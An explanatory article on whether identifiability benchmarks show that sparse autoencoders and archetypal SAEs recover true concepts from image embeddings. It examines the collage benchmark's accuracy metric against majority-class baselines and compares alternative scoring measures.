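# Do identifiability benchmarks on image embeddings show that a dictionary method has recovered the true concepts?

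## Dictionary methods, concepts and identifiability

Dictionary methods break a neural network's internal vectors into parts that each, ideally, stand for something a person could name, such as a wheel or the colour red. Researchers use them on vision models because nobody can read the vectors directly. With ordinary photographs, it is hard to check whether a method has found the right parts because there is no list of what the model represents. Researchers building an identifiability benchmark supply such a list by choosing what goes into each image. They then run the images through a vision model and score the dictionary method by how closely its parts match what they put in.

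### Embeddings as sums of atoms

An embedding is the vector of numbers a trained vision model uses to represent an image or a patch of one. What it captures depends on how the model was trained. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million captioned images. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between every image and its own caption (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles) and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. As a result, images that people would describe alike tend to have embeddings that are close together. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained without text on 142 million images. The network learns to agree with a slowly changing copy of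 itself that receives a different crop of the same image. It also learns to match the copy's output for patches that are hidden from the network. The model produces one vector for the whole image and one for each patch, with 1,536 numbers per vector in the largest version.

A single coordinate of such a vector seldom means much. The more promising idea is that an embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each concept in the picture. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on a small scale in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, and the embeddings of the two single pictures added up to roughly the embedding of the joint one. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together behaved the same way. Over ten such examples, the sums matched better than a baseline in the embeddings, but not in the raw pixels. Ten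 examples are few, and Klindt and colleagues point out that addition must fail for some pictures. A blue triangle with a red square contains the same four concepts as a red triangle with a blue square, so a plain sum would give both pictures the same embedding.

If the idea holds even approximately, one can try to recover the terms of the sum. Stack n embeddings, each with d numbers, as the rows of a matrix A. A dictionary method looks for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

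A ≈ ZD

D is the dictionary. It has k rows, and each row is an atom, a vector as long as an embedding. Z is the code, with one row per embedding and one column per atom. Written out for embedding i, the equation reads

aᵢ ≈ zᵢ₁d₁ + zᵢ₂d₂ + … + zᵢₖdₖ

A unit is the position in the code that belongs to one atom, and its activation zᵢⱼ is the atom's weight for a given image. The method chooses Z and D to make the squared error ‖A − ZD‖² small, while allowing at most s nonzero activations per embedding (‖zᵢ‖₀ ≤ s). It keeps the code sparse in this way because any one image contains only a few of the things that images can contain.

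Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the dictionary has three atoms: dog = (1, 0), ball = (0, 1) and grass = (0.6, 0.8).

| Image | Embedding | Dog | Ball | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a ball | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty lawn | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Dog on a lawn | (4, 4) | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The last three columns are the activations. The empty lawn's embedding, (3, 4), could also be 3 dogs plus 4 balls, but sparsity favors the lawn because it needs only one active unit instead of two. Sparsity does not help with the dog on the lawn, because 4 dogs plus 4 balls also gives (4, 4) with two active units. Three atoms in two dimensions exaggerate the problem, but real dictionaries also usually have more atoms than coordinates. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses five atoms per coordinate, or 3,840 for a DINOv2 embedding with 768 numbers. The same paper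 introduced the collage benchmark, in which each image combines four known objects.

### Sparse autoencoders and their predecessors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the activations with a small neural network, usually a single layer. The network multiplies the embedding by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a function that sets most of the entries to zero. Multiplying the result by D approximates the original embedding, and training adjusts both the network and D to reduce the approximation error.

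The common SAE variants differ mainly in how they set activations to zero. The oldest, often called vanilla, uses the ReLU function to replace negative values with zero and adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the activations, to the training loss. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. It is the most popular choice at present, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026). A JumpReLU SAE sets to zero every value below a threshold, which is learned for each unit during training. All three have drawbacks. According to *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), the L1 penalty makes activations systematically too small, while TopK can yield quite different atoms when training starts from a different random seed.

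Fel and colleagues instead constrain the dictionary. In their archetypal SAE (A-SAE), each atom must be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Averaging over hundreds of millions of patch embeddings is impractical, so they first condense the data into 32,000 cluster centres and average those. The relaxed form, RA-SAE, lets each atom differ from such an average by a small, bounded amount.

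Several much older techniques solve the same equation under other constraints and serve as comparisons for SAEs. K-means allows each embedding only one atom, the centre of its cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires atoms to be at right angles to one another but does not require sparsity. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix. Independent component analysis (ICA) makes the activations as statistically independent as possible. SAEs have overtaken these methods largely because they train on huge datasets and reconstruct embeddings well. In Fel and colleagues' tests on DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms, a TopK SAE accounted for about 90% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 67% for Semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that allows negative data.

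### Identifiability up to order and scale

Good reconstruction does not show that the atoms are the right ones. Take any invertible k × k matrix M. Then

ZD = (ZM⁻¹)(MD)

so the dictionary MD, with the code ZM⁻¹, rebuilds the data exactly as well as the original pair. Some choices of M are harmless. If M lists the atoms in another order, the columns of the code change places with them and nothing of substance is different. If M doubles the length of an atom, the matching activations halve. Two solutions that differ only in these ways are equivalent up to order and scale (where a method allows negative activations, one adds "and sign"). Any other M blends atoms with each other and so gives a different set of concepts.

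Identifiability means that the data and the assumptions together rule out solutions that blend the true features, so every solution that fits is equivalent to the true one up to order and scale. Chen and colleagues' definition also allows a method with more atoms than features to split a feature into several atoms that each cover part of it, because in practice nobody knows how many features there are.

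Suppose a set of drawings shows shapes that are red or green and round or square. Each drawing's embedding is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and the four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. One dictionary has the atoms *red*, *green*, *circle* and *square*, and each drawing uses two of them. Another has the atoms *red circle*, *red square*, *green circle* and *green square*, and each drawing uses one. Both dictionaries have four atoms and reconstruct every embedding exactly. Sparsity favours the second dictionary, even if the concepts we want are colours and shapes. The second dictionary uses one active atom per drawing instead of two, and when all atoms have length 1, its L1 penalty per drawing is √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of 2.

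Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, fed two sets of two features through a toy network with two hidden dimensions and trained SAEs on what came out. Only one of the first five SAEs found even a single input feature; the other atoms represented combinations of features. Letting the features occur alone in 75% of the samples helped somewhat, but not reliably. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no method that learns from reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together.

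The activations can also be ambiguous even after the dictionary is fixed, as with the dog on the lawn. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the same inputs equally accurately but activate different units.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if every training run gives the same answer, and structurally identifiable if that answer matches the hidden factors behind the data. Agreement between runs is easy to measure on any data. Fel and colleagues match the atoms of two runs one to one and average the cosine similarities; on DINOv2 they report 0.54 for TopK, 0.71 for the vanilla SAE and 0.93 for RA-SAE. They interpret a value near 0.5 as a sign that half the atoms survive a rerun,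 although the average would be the same if every atom had rotated by sixty degrees. Either way, TopK does badly, and poor agreement between runs rules out reliable recovery of any ground truth. High agreement does not establish recovery, because a method could return *red circle* and the three other colour-shape combinations in every run and still miss the separate colours and shapes. Testing structural identifiability requires knowing the true factors, which is why benchmarks with known contents exist.

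### Three meanings of "true concept"

The colour and shape example assumes that the person who made the drawings knows what the true concepts are. Anders and colleagues had assumed the same. After a reader worked through the mathematics of their first dataset, one of them conceded in a comment under the post that the actual features in the data were "not the ones that I wanted them to be". If only four kinds of data point ever occur, treating each pair as one concept is at least as natural as treating its parts as separate concepts.

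"True concept" can mean a ground-truth factor (a property that a dataset's makers controlled or labelled), a direction in the embedding that the vision model uses for its task, or a category that people recognise. Fel and colleagues use more than one of these meanings. In their collage benchmark, the true concepts are the objects they pasted into the images. In their plausibility test, the "true" directions are the weight vectors in the last layer of a classifier, and the score is the average alignment between each class's vector and its closest atom. For a vision transformer and a dictionary of about 32,000 atoms, the TopK SAE scored 0.29 on that test and the best RA-SAE scored 0.50. Their examples from natural photographs rely on human recognition. One unit is active on barbers but not on their clients, and another is active on the shadows of dogs.

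The shadow unit shows how the meanings can differ. Suppose a benchmark contains only sunny photographs, and its makers recorded only whether a dog is present. The unit would be active when, and only when, there is a dog, so it would count as a match for the factor "dog". A person who saw which patches activate it would call it "dog's shadow". Fel and colleagues suggest that the vision model may use the direction to help judge depth, but a picture of where the unit is active cannot establish that. Testing it would require altering the direction and observing what changes. On an overcast day the unit would be inactive even with the dog in plain view, but a benchmark of only sunny photographs could not reveal this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that one can tell two properties apart only by observing cases where one changes and the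 other does not.

Some researchers hope that the meanings will mostly coincide. Klindt and colleagues assume that true features are more interpretable to people than mixtures of them, which would let human judgement stand in for the missing ground truth. This assumption is reasonable for elephants and pink balls, but less safe for features that are useful to a network and that people have no word for. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a 2026 analysis of feature extraction and steering, warns that a label people can attach to a feature may not describe the feature's role in the model's computation. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), identifiability is necessary for reliable estimates but not sufficient for interpretability, because a uniquely determined factor may not correspond to anything people find meaningful.

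### From a score to trust in the method

An identifiability score is a number for how closely the learned units match the ground-truth factors. Nobody wants a dictionary method for the sake of pictures whose contents are already on file, so the interest of a high score lies in an inference that goes well beyond those pictures:

1. On images with known contents, the method gets a high identifiability score.
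2. So its units have recovered the ground-truth factors.
3. So its built-in assumptions suit the way the vision model encodes concepts.
4. So one can trust its atoms on natural images, where nobody knows the factors.

Fel and colleagues write that if an SAE develops units for the predefined concepts, this is "strongly suggestive" of the right inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences among solutions that fit the data equally well. In their blog post on the work, *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), they make the stronger claim that RA-SAE's higher accuracy shows that the method ties each atom to "an actual concept from the data distribution".

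Each step can fail separately. Depending on what it counts, a score may be high even when the method has not recovered the factors. A method may also recover the factors of one artificial dataset because they happen to suit it. For example, a method that favours combined atoms would do well on the coloured shapes if their makers had labelled colour-shape pairs. The meaning of "concept" also tends to change between the benchmark and natural images, from what the makers controlled to what the model uses or what people recognise. The unit that detects a dog's shadow would pass as "dog" on the sunny benchmark, but a user searching cloudy photographs with it would find no dogs.

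## The collage benchmark and its results

Fel and colleagues ran twelve dictionary methods on the collage benchmark (in full, the Soft Identifiability Benchmark). On every vision model they tried, their two archetypal SAEs averaged between 0.94 and 0.97 out of 1, and none of the other ten methods averaged above 0.85. The meaning of this gap depends on how they made the images and how they counted a match.

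### Building the collages

The benchmark uses twelve themed sets of objects made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator: animals, birds, books, candy, cards, cocktails, flowers, gems, landscapes, planets, potions and watches. Each set has 9 to 20 different objects. For each set, a program made 4,000 collages of four different objects from that set, 2,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

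Fel and colleagues ran each collage through four pretrained vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on captioned images, as CLIP is), a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet50, an older convolutional network. From each model they took the pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole image. They trained the dictionary methods on these vectors alone and used the list of objects in each collage only for scoring.

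Each dictionary has exactly as many atoms as the set has objects, so a perfect result would be one atom per object. This makes the task easier than ordinary use in two ways. First, the number of concepts is known, whereas nobody knows it for natural photographs. Second, 20 atoms in a space of several hundred dimensions will almost always be linearly independent, and then only one set of activations can produce a given sum of atoms. The benchmark therefore has no case like the dog on the lawn, which had two equally sparse descriptions. The task is harder in one way, because the dictionary has no spare atoms for colour, position in the collage or anything else the embeddings may encode.

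Fel and colleagues require the four objects in a collage to be distinct but give no other rule for drawing them. The rule matters most for the small sets of objects. Nine objects allow only 126 combinations of four, so if all were equally likely, each would appear about 16 times in training, and almost every test collage would repeat one from the training half. Twenty objects allow 4,845 combinations, and about two thirds of the test collages would show a combination that was not in training.

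### The accuracy formula

For object j, the score is

Accuracyⱼ = max over i and λ of P((zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is 1 if the object is in the collage and 0 if it is not, zᵢ is the activation of unit i, and λ is a threshold. Each pair of a unit and a threshold classifies the object as present when the unit's activation exceeds the threshold. The score is the highest share of collages that any pair classifies correctly. Fel and colleagues used the 1st to 100th percentiles of the activations as thresholds.

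Suppose two of five collages contain a ruby, and a unit's activations are 0.9 and 0.6 on those two and 0.7, 0.1 and 0 on the others. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies only the collage at 0.7, as a false positive, and a threshold of 0.8 misses only the ruby at 0.6. No threshold classifies all five correctly, so this unit's best accuracy is 0.8, and the ruby scores 0.8 unless another unit does better.

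Fel and colleagues describe the test as asking whether each object has its "own box", with one threshold that works for all of them. The formula is more lenient, because each object can have its own threshold and two objects can be matched to the same unit. A score of 0.8 is also less impressive than it sounds, since each object is missing from most collages and always answering "absent" would be right more than half the time. Fel and colleagues also don't say whether they picked the best unit and threshold on the training collages or on the test collages they scored.

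### The archetypal constraint

An archetypal SAE differs from an ordinary one only in how it builds the dictionary:

D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the reference points to be averaged, and each row of W holds one atom's weights. Λ holds the small corrections that RA-SAE allows, and a constant δ limits their size. In the strict version, A-SAE, Λ is zero. Training adjusts W and Λ but not C. Every training step replaces negative weights with zero and rescales each row of W to sum to one. The rest of the model can come from any SAE, and Fel and colleagues built RA-SAE on TopK. For C they compared five ways of condensing the data, including several designed to find outliers, and k-means worked best.

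In geometric terms, the strict version keeps every atom inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. Fel and colleagues had two reasons to expect this to help. One is that an atom far from every embedding may point in a direction that the vision model never uses. The other comes from the way an ordinary SAE learns. Each training step moves the dictionary in proportion to

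ZᵀA − ZᵀZD

The first term is a combination of data points and pulls the atoms towards the data. The second is a combination of the current atoms, so it carries forward their random initial values. Fel and colleagues suggest that the second term can dominate, in which case the atoms drift away from the data and two runs produce different atoms.

They also prove a bound on how far two archetypal dictionaries with k atoms can differ when their datasets A and A′ differ by at most ε:

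‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k·ε + 2√k·min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

If the datasets are identical, ε is zero and so is the first term of the bound. The second term remains, and it is at least as large as the distance between any two dictionaries inside the hull, so the bound holds whether or not reruns agree.

The measured agreement between runs, 0.93 for RA-SAE on DINOv2, is now also in doubt. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the archetypal runs all begin from the same k-means centres. Because W starts as the identity matrix, the first k centres are the initial atoms, and two runs have identical dictionaries before training begins. They then gave the runs different random starts, using activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAE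 and 0.17 for a plain TopK SAE. In this setting, the archetypal constraint slowed agreement between runs. They leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, and the collage score could be one, because it does not depend on agreement between runs.

### Scores on the collages

These are the average accuracies over the twelve sets. The table omits sparse PCA and singular value decomposition (SVD), which score almost the same as PCA.

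| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.763 |
| PCA | 0.798 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
| ICA | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| Vanilla SAE | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.822 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.805 |
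| A-SAE | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| RA-SAE | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.959 |

The ordinary SAEs do no better than the techniques they replaced. Semi-NMF, one of those older techniques, beats all three SAEs on every vision model. A-SAE scores 13 to 15 percentage points above TopK. It also scores slightly higher than its relaxed version, RA-SAE, throughout, although Fel and colleagues single out RA-SAE in their text.

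On individual sets, too, every archetypal score is higher than every score from the other methods. Across all twelve sets and four models, the lowest archetypal score is 0.8901, for A-SAE on DINOv2's embeddings of cocktails, and the highest score of any other method is 0.8900, for ICA on ResNet50's embeddings of gems. A-SAE leads TopK by only 5 points on the cocktails (0.890 against 0.841), but by 25 on ResNet50's embeddings of flowers (0.989 against 0.744). Most of the ordinary methods do worst on flowers. K-means on DINOv2, for example, scores 0.667 on flowers and 0.814 on gems. But A-SAE gets its highest score on flowers, 0.994 with ViT.

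Fel and colleagues don't report error bars or the number of training runs for this benchmark. A-SAE leads TopK in every set, by an average of 13 to 15 points, which is unlikely to be noise. The difference between A-SAE and RA-SAE could well be noise. It averages under half a point, and which method leads varies by set, with A-SAE 4 points ahead on ResNet50's flowers and RA-SAE 1.6 points ahead on SigLIP's watches.

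### Why averages of collages might point at objects

Fel and colleagues argue that the constraint keeps atoms close to the data. They do not explain why such an atom should represent a single object. This is puzzling for collages, because every data point contains four objects.

In a simple model, a collage's embedding is the average of four object vectors, and all combinations are equally common. With a set of twelve gems, the average of all the collages that contain a ruby gives the ruby vector a weight of one quarter, and the other eleven gems share the remaining three quarters. No weighted average of collages can give any object a weight above one quarter, so the pure ruby vector lies outside the hull, where A-SAE cannot reach it.

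Now subtract the mean of all the collages from every embedding first. Write r for the ruby vector and m for the mean of the twelve object vectors, which is also the mean of the collages. The average of the ruby collages becomes

(1/4)r + (3/4)·(12m − r)/11 − m = (2/11)(r − m)

It now points exactly from the mean towards the ruby. It is short, but identifiability doesn't depend on scale. So if the embeddings are centred, the hull contains an atom in the right direction for every object, and the constraint suits collages well. Without centring, the constraint forces every atom to be a blend.

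It is not entirely clear which case applies. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the data, which includes subtracting the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung report that neither the public notebook nor the public code library does so. The collage scores suggest that these embeddings were centred. SVD is the same computation as PCA but without subtracting the mean, and the two methods' scores agree to within 0.0002 on every set and every model. Embeddings with a mean of zero would produce this agreement, but so would a version of PCA that skips the subtraction.

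Even with centring, the hull constraint cannot be the whole explanation. Convex-NMF, an older method, also builds its atoms as weighted averages of data points, yet it has the lowest average score on all four models. K-means atoms are averages too, but K-means can activate only one unit per collage when four objects are present, a handicap Convex-NMF does not share. Something else about the archetypal SAEs must contribute, perhaps the encoder or the starting point. Training a TopK SAE from the same reference points, without the constraint, would help separate these possibilities. Brzozowski and Chung used that control in their study of agreement between runs, but Fel and colleagues do not report it for the collages.

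### The plausibility benchmark

Fel and colleagues' second benchmark needs no artificial images. It compares the atoms with a classifier's weight vectors, one vector vᵢ for each of c classes:

Plausibility = (1/c) Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨vᵢ, dⱼ⟩

The inner product ⟨vᵢ, dⱼ⟩ is the cosine similarity if both vectors have length 1. As with the collages, the same atom can serve several classes.

With ResNet50, the archetypal SAEs score between 0.58 and 0.62 at every dictionary size from 512 to about 32,000 atoms, while TopK never exceeds 0.33. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, the result depends on the size of the dictionary and on δ, the bound on how far atoms may leave the hull:

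| ConvNeXt | 512 atoms | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| A-SAE | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

With 512 or 1,000 atoms, RA-SAE scores below TopK at both of these values of δ. The best setting for the largest dictionary is the worst for the smallest. A-SAE and RA-SAE with δ = 0.01 both beat TopK at every size on all three models, so the constraint itself does well here. The exceptions involve the relaxation, and they show that RA-SAE does not always beat TopK.

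Fel and colleagues do not give a chance level for these low scores. In 2,048 dimensions, the width they give for ConvNeXt, the closest of 32,000 random directions to a given vector would have a cosine of roughly 0.09 with it. For a dictionary of that size, TopK's 0.17 is about twice the chance level, and the archetypal scores are four to six times chance. But averaging may explain the archetypal scores. A trained classifier's weight vector for a class tends to point towards the average embedding of that class, and archetypal atoms are averages of embeddings from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which vision classifiers commonly train. The atoms would therefore align somewhat with the classifier's weights even if the dictionary had separated nothing finer than groups of similar images.

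### From the scores to the conclusion

Fel and colleagues base their case for reading the collage score as evidence about concepts on theorems that an autoencoder that learns by reconstruction is not guaranteed to find the factors behind its data unless its inductive biases (its built-in tendencies toward certain solutions) match the way the data arose. Fel and colleagues therefore consider success on the benchmark "strongly suggestive" of the right inductive biases, which they take to mean that the SAE captures the mechanism the model uses to encode concepts.

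The hedge "no guarantee" is appropriate, because a method could still succeed by luck or through some feature of the collages. But Fel and colleagues make it in the paragraph that motivates the benchmark. In the paragraph on results, they write without qualification that RA-SAE "enhances its ability to discern the true underlying structure of the data". In their lay summary for ICML 2025, the conference where the work was published, they write that the benchmarks measure whether concepts "align with ground truth". The conference abstract is also a little bolder than the preprint's. In the preprint's abstract they credit the constraint with better stability, and in the conference abstract they credit it with better "stability and plausibility".

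The paper and the blog post also describe the losing methods differently. According to the paper, standard SAEs struggle to recover the true factors. In the blog post, Fel and colleagues say that standard SAEs "do a decent job" on the collages but often fuse objects or fail to isolate them. Both descriptions refer to scores of about 0.8, and how good 0.8 is depends on what a method that had learned nothing would score.

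The benchmark also differs from the setting where its conclusion is meant to apply. For natural images, Fel and colleagues train on patch embeddings, with thousands of atoms and usually more atoms than dimensions. For the collages, which are visually simpler than photographs, they train on pooled embeddings with at most 20 atoms. A method's inductive biases could be right for one setting and wrong for the other.

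### Missing settings and later use

Fel and colleagues do not report several settings needed to rerun the benchmark. One is the sparsity, which could affect the ranking. A collage contains four objects, so a TopK SAE with K = 4 would have the right number of active units. The 90% sparsity of their main comparison on DINOv2 would leave at most two of the 20 units active, too few to represent four objects separately. They also do not say what C was. They could not have used 32,000 cluster centres, as they did for ImageNet, because the collage set has only 2,000 training embeddings. The published code does not obviously supply these settings. The front page of the Kempner Institute's *Overcomplete*, the library that accompanies the work, marks its notebook on archetypal SAEs as "coming soon" and lists none for the collages.

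No other group appears to have published a rerun of the collage benchmark with its original score. Researchers have taken up the method more readily than the test. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an RA-SAE to study image generators, and it shows how hard it is to check units on ordinary pictures. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to name one unit's concept, it described a ring in the foreground, although the unit was active on the wood behind the ring. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) instead uses labelled regions of photographs as ground truth and compares units with them.

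The experiment most similar to the collage benchmark is by Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*. They arranged four pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in a two-by-two grid. They used a single picture per class and trained TopK, JumpReLU and vanilla SAEs, but no archetypal SAE, on 2,000 collages. To check the dictionaries, they took two collages that differ in one object, swapped the contributions of the two differing concepts between the embeddings, and compared the similarity of the edited pair with that of the original pair. The median difference stayed within 10% for nearly all settings, and they concluded that the dictionaries adequately represent the concepts.

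That seems to conflict with Fel and colleagues' poor scores for the same kinds of SAE, but the swap test is very easy to pass. An edit that changed nothing would leave the similarity unchanged and score perfectly. In a separate test, Roberts and colleagues found that removing shared concepts from one image lowered the similarity in 86% to 95% of pairs, so the edits have some effect. But a unit that mixed two objects could have the same effect, so the quality of standard SAEs on collages is still an open question.

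## What the collage score counts

Most objects are missing from most collages, so a unit that never fires is usually right. With four objects in each collage, "always absent" is correct for an object 80% of the time if the set has 20 objects, and 55.6% of the time if it has nine. These rates are a baseline for judging the ordinary SAEs' averages of about 0.8. Fel and colleagues do not report the rates, or the rescaled scores and worked examples below. All are calculated from the published formula and tables.

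### The majority-class rate

In the accuracy formula, the highest candidate threshold for each unit is the unit's largest activation. No activation exceeds this threshold, so using it classifies the object as absent from every collage. This is true for every method and object, so an object's accuracy cannot fall below the share of collages that lack it, provided the thresholds come from the same collages as the score.

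That share is the majority-class rate. Each collage contains exactly four of the c objects in its set and lacks the other c − 4, so the average rate over the objects is

1 − 4/c

The rate has this value even if some objects appear more often than others. If the collage program could paste the same object twice, it would be higher, at (1 − 1/c)⁴ for random draws.

| Objects in the set | Four distinct objects | Repeats possible |
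|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.556 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.656 |
| 13 | 0.692 | 0.726 |
| 17 | 0.765 | 0.785 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.815 |

Fel and colleagues say that the sets have 9 to 20 objects, but not how many each one has. If a set's score is a plain average over its objects, it cannot be lower than the set's majority-class rate, so the scores limit how large each set can be. The lowest score for flowers is 0.610, from Convex-NMF on ResNet50. Eleven flowers would make the rate 0.636, so there are at most ten. By the same reasoning, there are at most 13 landscapes and 16 watches (the lowest watch score is just 0.0003 too low to allow 17). Animals, birds, books, candy, cards and planets can have at most 17 objects each. Only cocktails, gems and potions could have 20, so at least one of those three sets must have that many.

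The same three sets can be used to check whether objects repeat within a collage. If they could repeat, the majority-class rate with 20 objects would be 0.8145, and chance variation over 2,000 test collages would shift it by about 0.0005. K-means on DINOv2's embeddings scores between 0.8095 and 0.8137 on these sets, so whichever set has 20 objects scores too low for repeats to be allowed. This agrees with Fel and colleagues' description of four distinct objects.

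### Rescaled scores

To see how much a method adds, subtract the majority-class rate and divide by the most that anyone could add:

Rescaled score = (score − rate) / (1 − rate)

A score of 0 now means the unit does no better than always answering "absent", and 1 still means it is perfect. For a single object, the rescaled score is the number of correct detections minus the number of false alarms, all divided by the number of collages that contain the object. A unit that detects half of the rubies with no false alarms scores 0.5.

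Here are the scores on DINOv2's embeddings for gems and flowers, assuming 20 gems and ten flowers, the largest sizes that the tables permit.

| Method | Gems, published | Gems, rescaled | Flowers, published | Flowers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.814 | 0.07 | 0.667 | 0.17 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.856 | 0.28 | 0.736 | 0.34 |
| TopK SAE | 0.850 | 0.25 | 0.773 | 0.43 |
| A-SAE | 0.959 | 0.80 | 0.959 | 0.90 |

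On the gems, K-means is barely distinguishable from a method that has learned nothing. After subtracting false alarms, TopK's score of 0.850 amounts to detecting only one gem in four. Fel and colleagues call this "a decent job", which is generous if there really are 20 gems.

After rescaling, all four methods in the table do better on flowers than on gems. The ordinary methods' low published scores make the flowers set look harder than it is, because a set of ten has a much lower majority-class rate. A-SAE's published score is 0.959 on both sets, but on flowers that is a larger share of the possible improvement over that rate.

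These figures depend on the assumed set sizes. With 15 gems, the rescaled scores would be 0.30 for K-means, 0.44 for TopK and 0.85 for A-SAE. The assumed size cannot change the order of the methods within a set, because they all have the same majority-class rate. That rate makes weak methods look better than they are, but it does not explain why the archetypal SAEs lead. With 20 gems, rescaling increases A-SAE's lead over TopK from 0.11 to 0.54.

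### Different failures with the same score

Suppose a set has 20 objects and a dictionary finds ten of them perfectly but has no useful unit for the other ten. The ten successes score 1 each and the ten failures score 0.8 each, for an average of 0.90. A second dictionary has a unit for every object, but each unit fires in only half of the collages that contain its object and in no others. Each object appears in 20% of the collages, so each unit is wrong in 10% of them, and the second dictionary also scores 0.90. Someone searching for pictures of rubies would find half of them with the second dictionary, but with the first they would find all or none, depending on whether the ruby is one of the ten objects it finds.

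A-SAE's score of 0.959 on the gems is ambiguous in the same way. It could come from units that each detect about 80% of their gem's appearances, or from 16 perfect units and four gems that the dictionary misses entirely. Fel and colleagues publish averages for each set but no accuracies for individual objects, so readers can't tell from the tables which is the case.

A sparsity limit can produce the half-firing dictionary. If a TopK SAE has a perfect unit for each of 20 objects but only two units can be active at a time, it can detect only two of the four objects in each collage, so its score is at most 0.90. The maximum score is 0.85 with one active unit and 0.95 with three. A poor score may therefore mean that the units blend objects, or that the units are good but too few can fire at once.

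This gives a clue about the sparsity limit used on the collages, which Fel and colleagues don't report. If A-SAE scored 0.959 on the gems with a separate unit for each gem, more than three units per collage must have been active on average, whether the set has nine gems or 20. So A-SAE cannot have run at the 90% sparsity of the main comparison on DINOv2, which would allow at most two active units. Fel and colleagues also don't report whether the TopK SAE had the same limit.

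A dictionary can also fail by merging concepts. Suppose one unit fires whenever a ruby or an emerald is present, and other units merge the remaining gems in pairs. Under random draws from 20 objects, about 17% of the collages contain an emerald but no ruby, and these are the unit's only mistakes about rubies. It scores 0.83 for the ruby and, by the same calculation, 0.83 for the emerald. Because the formula lets objects share a unit, ten such units could cover all 20 gems while the other ten did nothing. This dictionary would score higher than K-means does on the gems, even though none of its units picks out a single gem.

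### Balanced accuracy and F1

Two common alternatives to accuracy deal differently with rare objects. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers among collages that contain the object with the share among collages that do not. F1 ignores correct "absent" answers:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Applied to the same examples with 20 objects, the three measures give these averages:

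| Dictionary | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Finds ten objects, misses ten | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Finds every object half the time | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Merges objects in pairs | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Both alternatives remove the high score for doing nothing. But balanced accuracy still gives the same score to the dictionary that finds half the objects and the one that finds every object half the time. It also gives the merged dictionary the highest score, even though that dictionary has no unit for any single object. This happens because the many collages without a ruby share half of the balanced score, so each false alarm lowers it only slightly.

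F1 separates all four dictionaries in the table, but only if missed objects score zero. If a researcher chose each unit and threshold to maximize F1, as Fel and colleagues do for accuracy, a unit that fired on every collage would score 0.33 for any object. The dictionary that misses ten objects would then average 0.67, the same as the one that finds every object half the time. Even with a better score than accuracy, researchers still need to report the hits and false alarms for each object.

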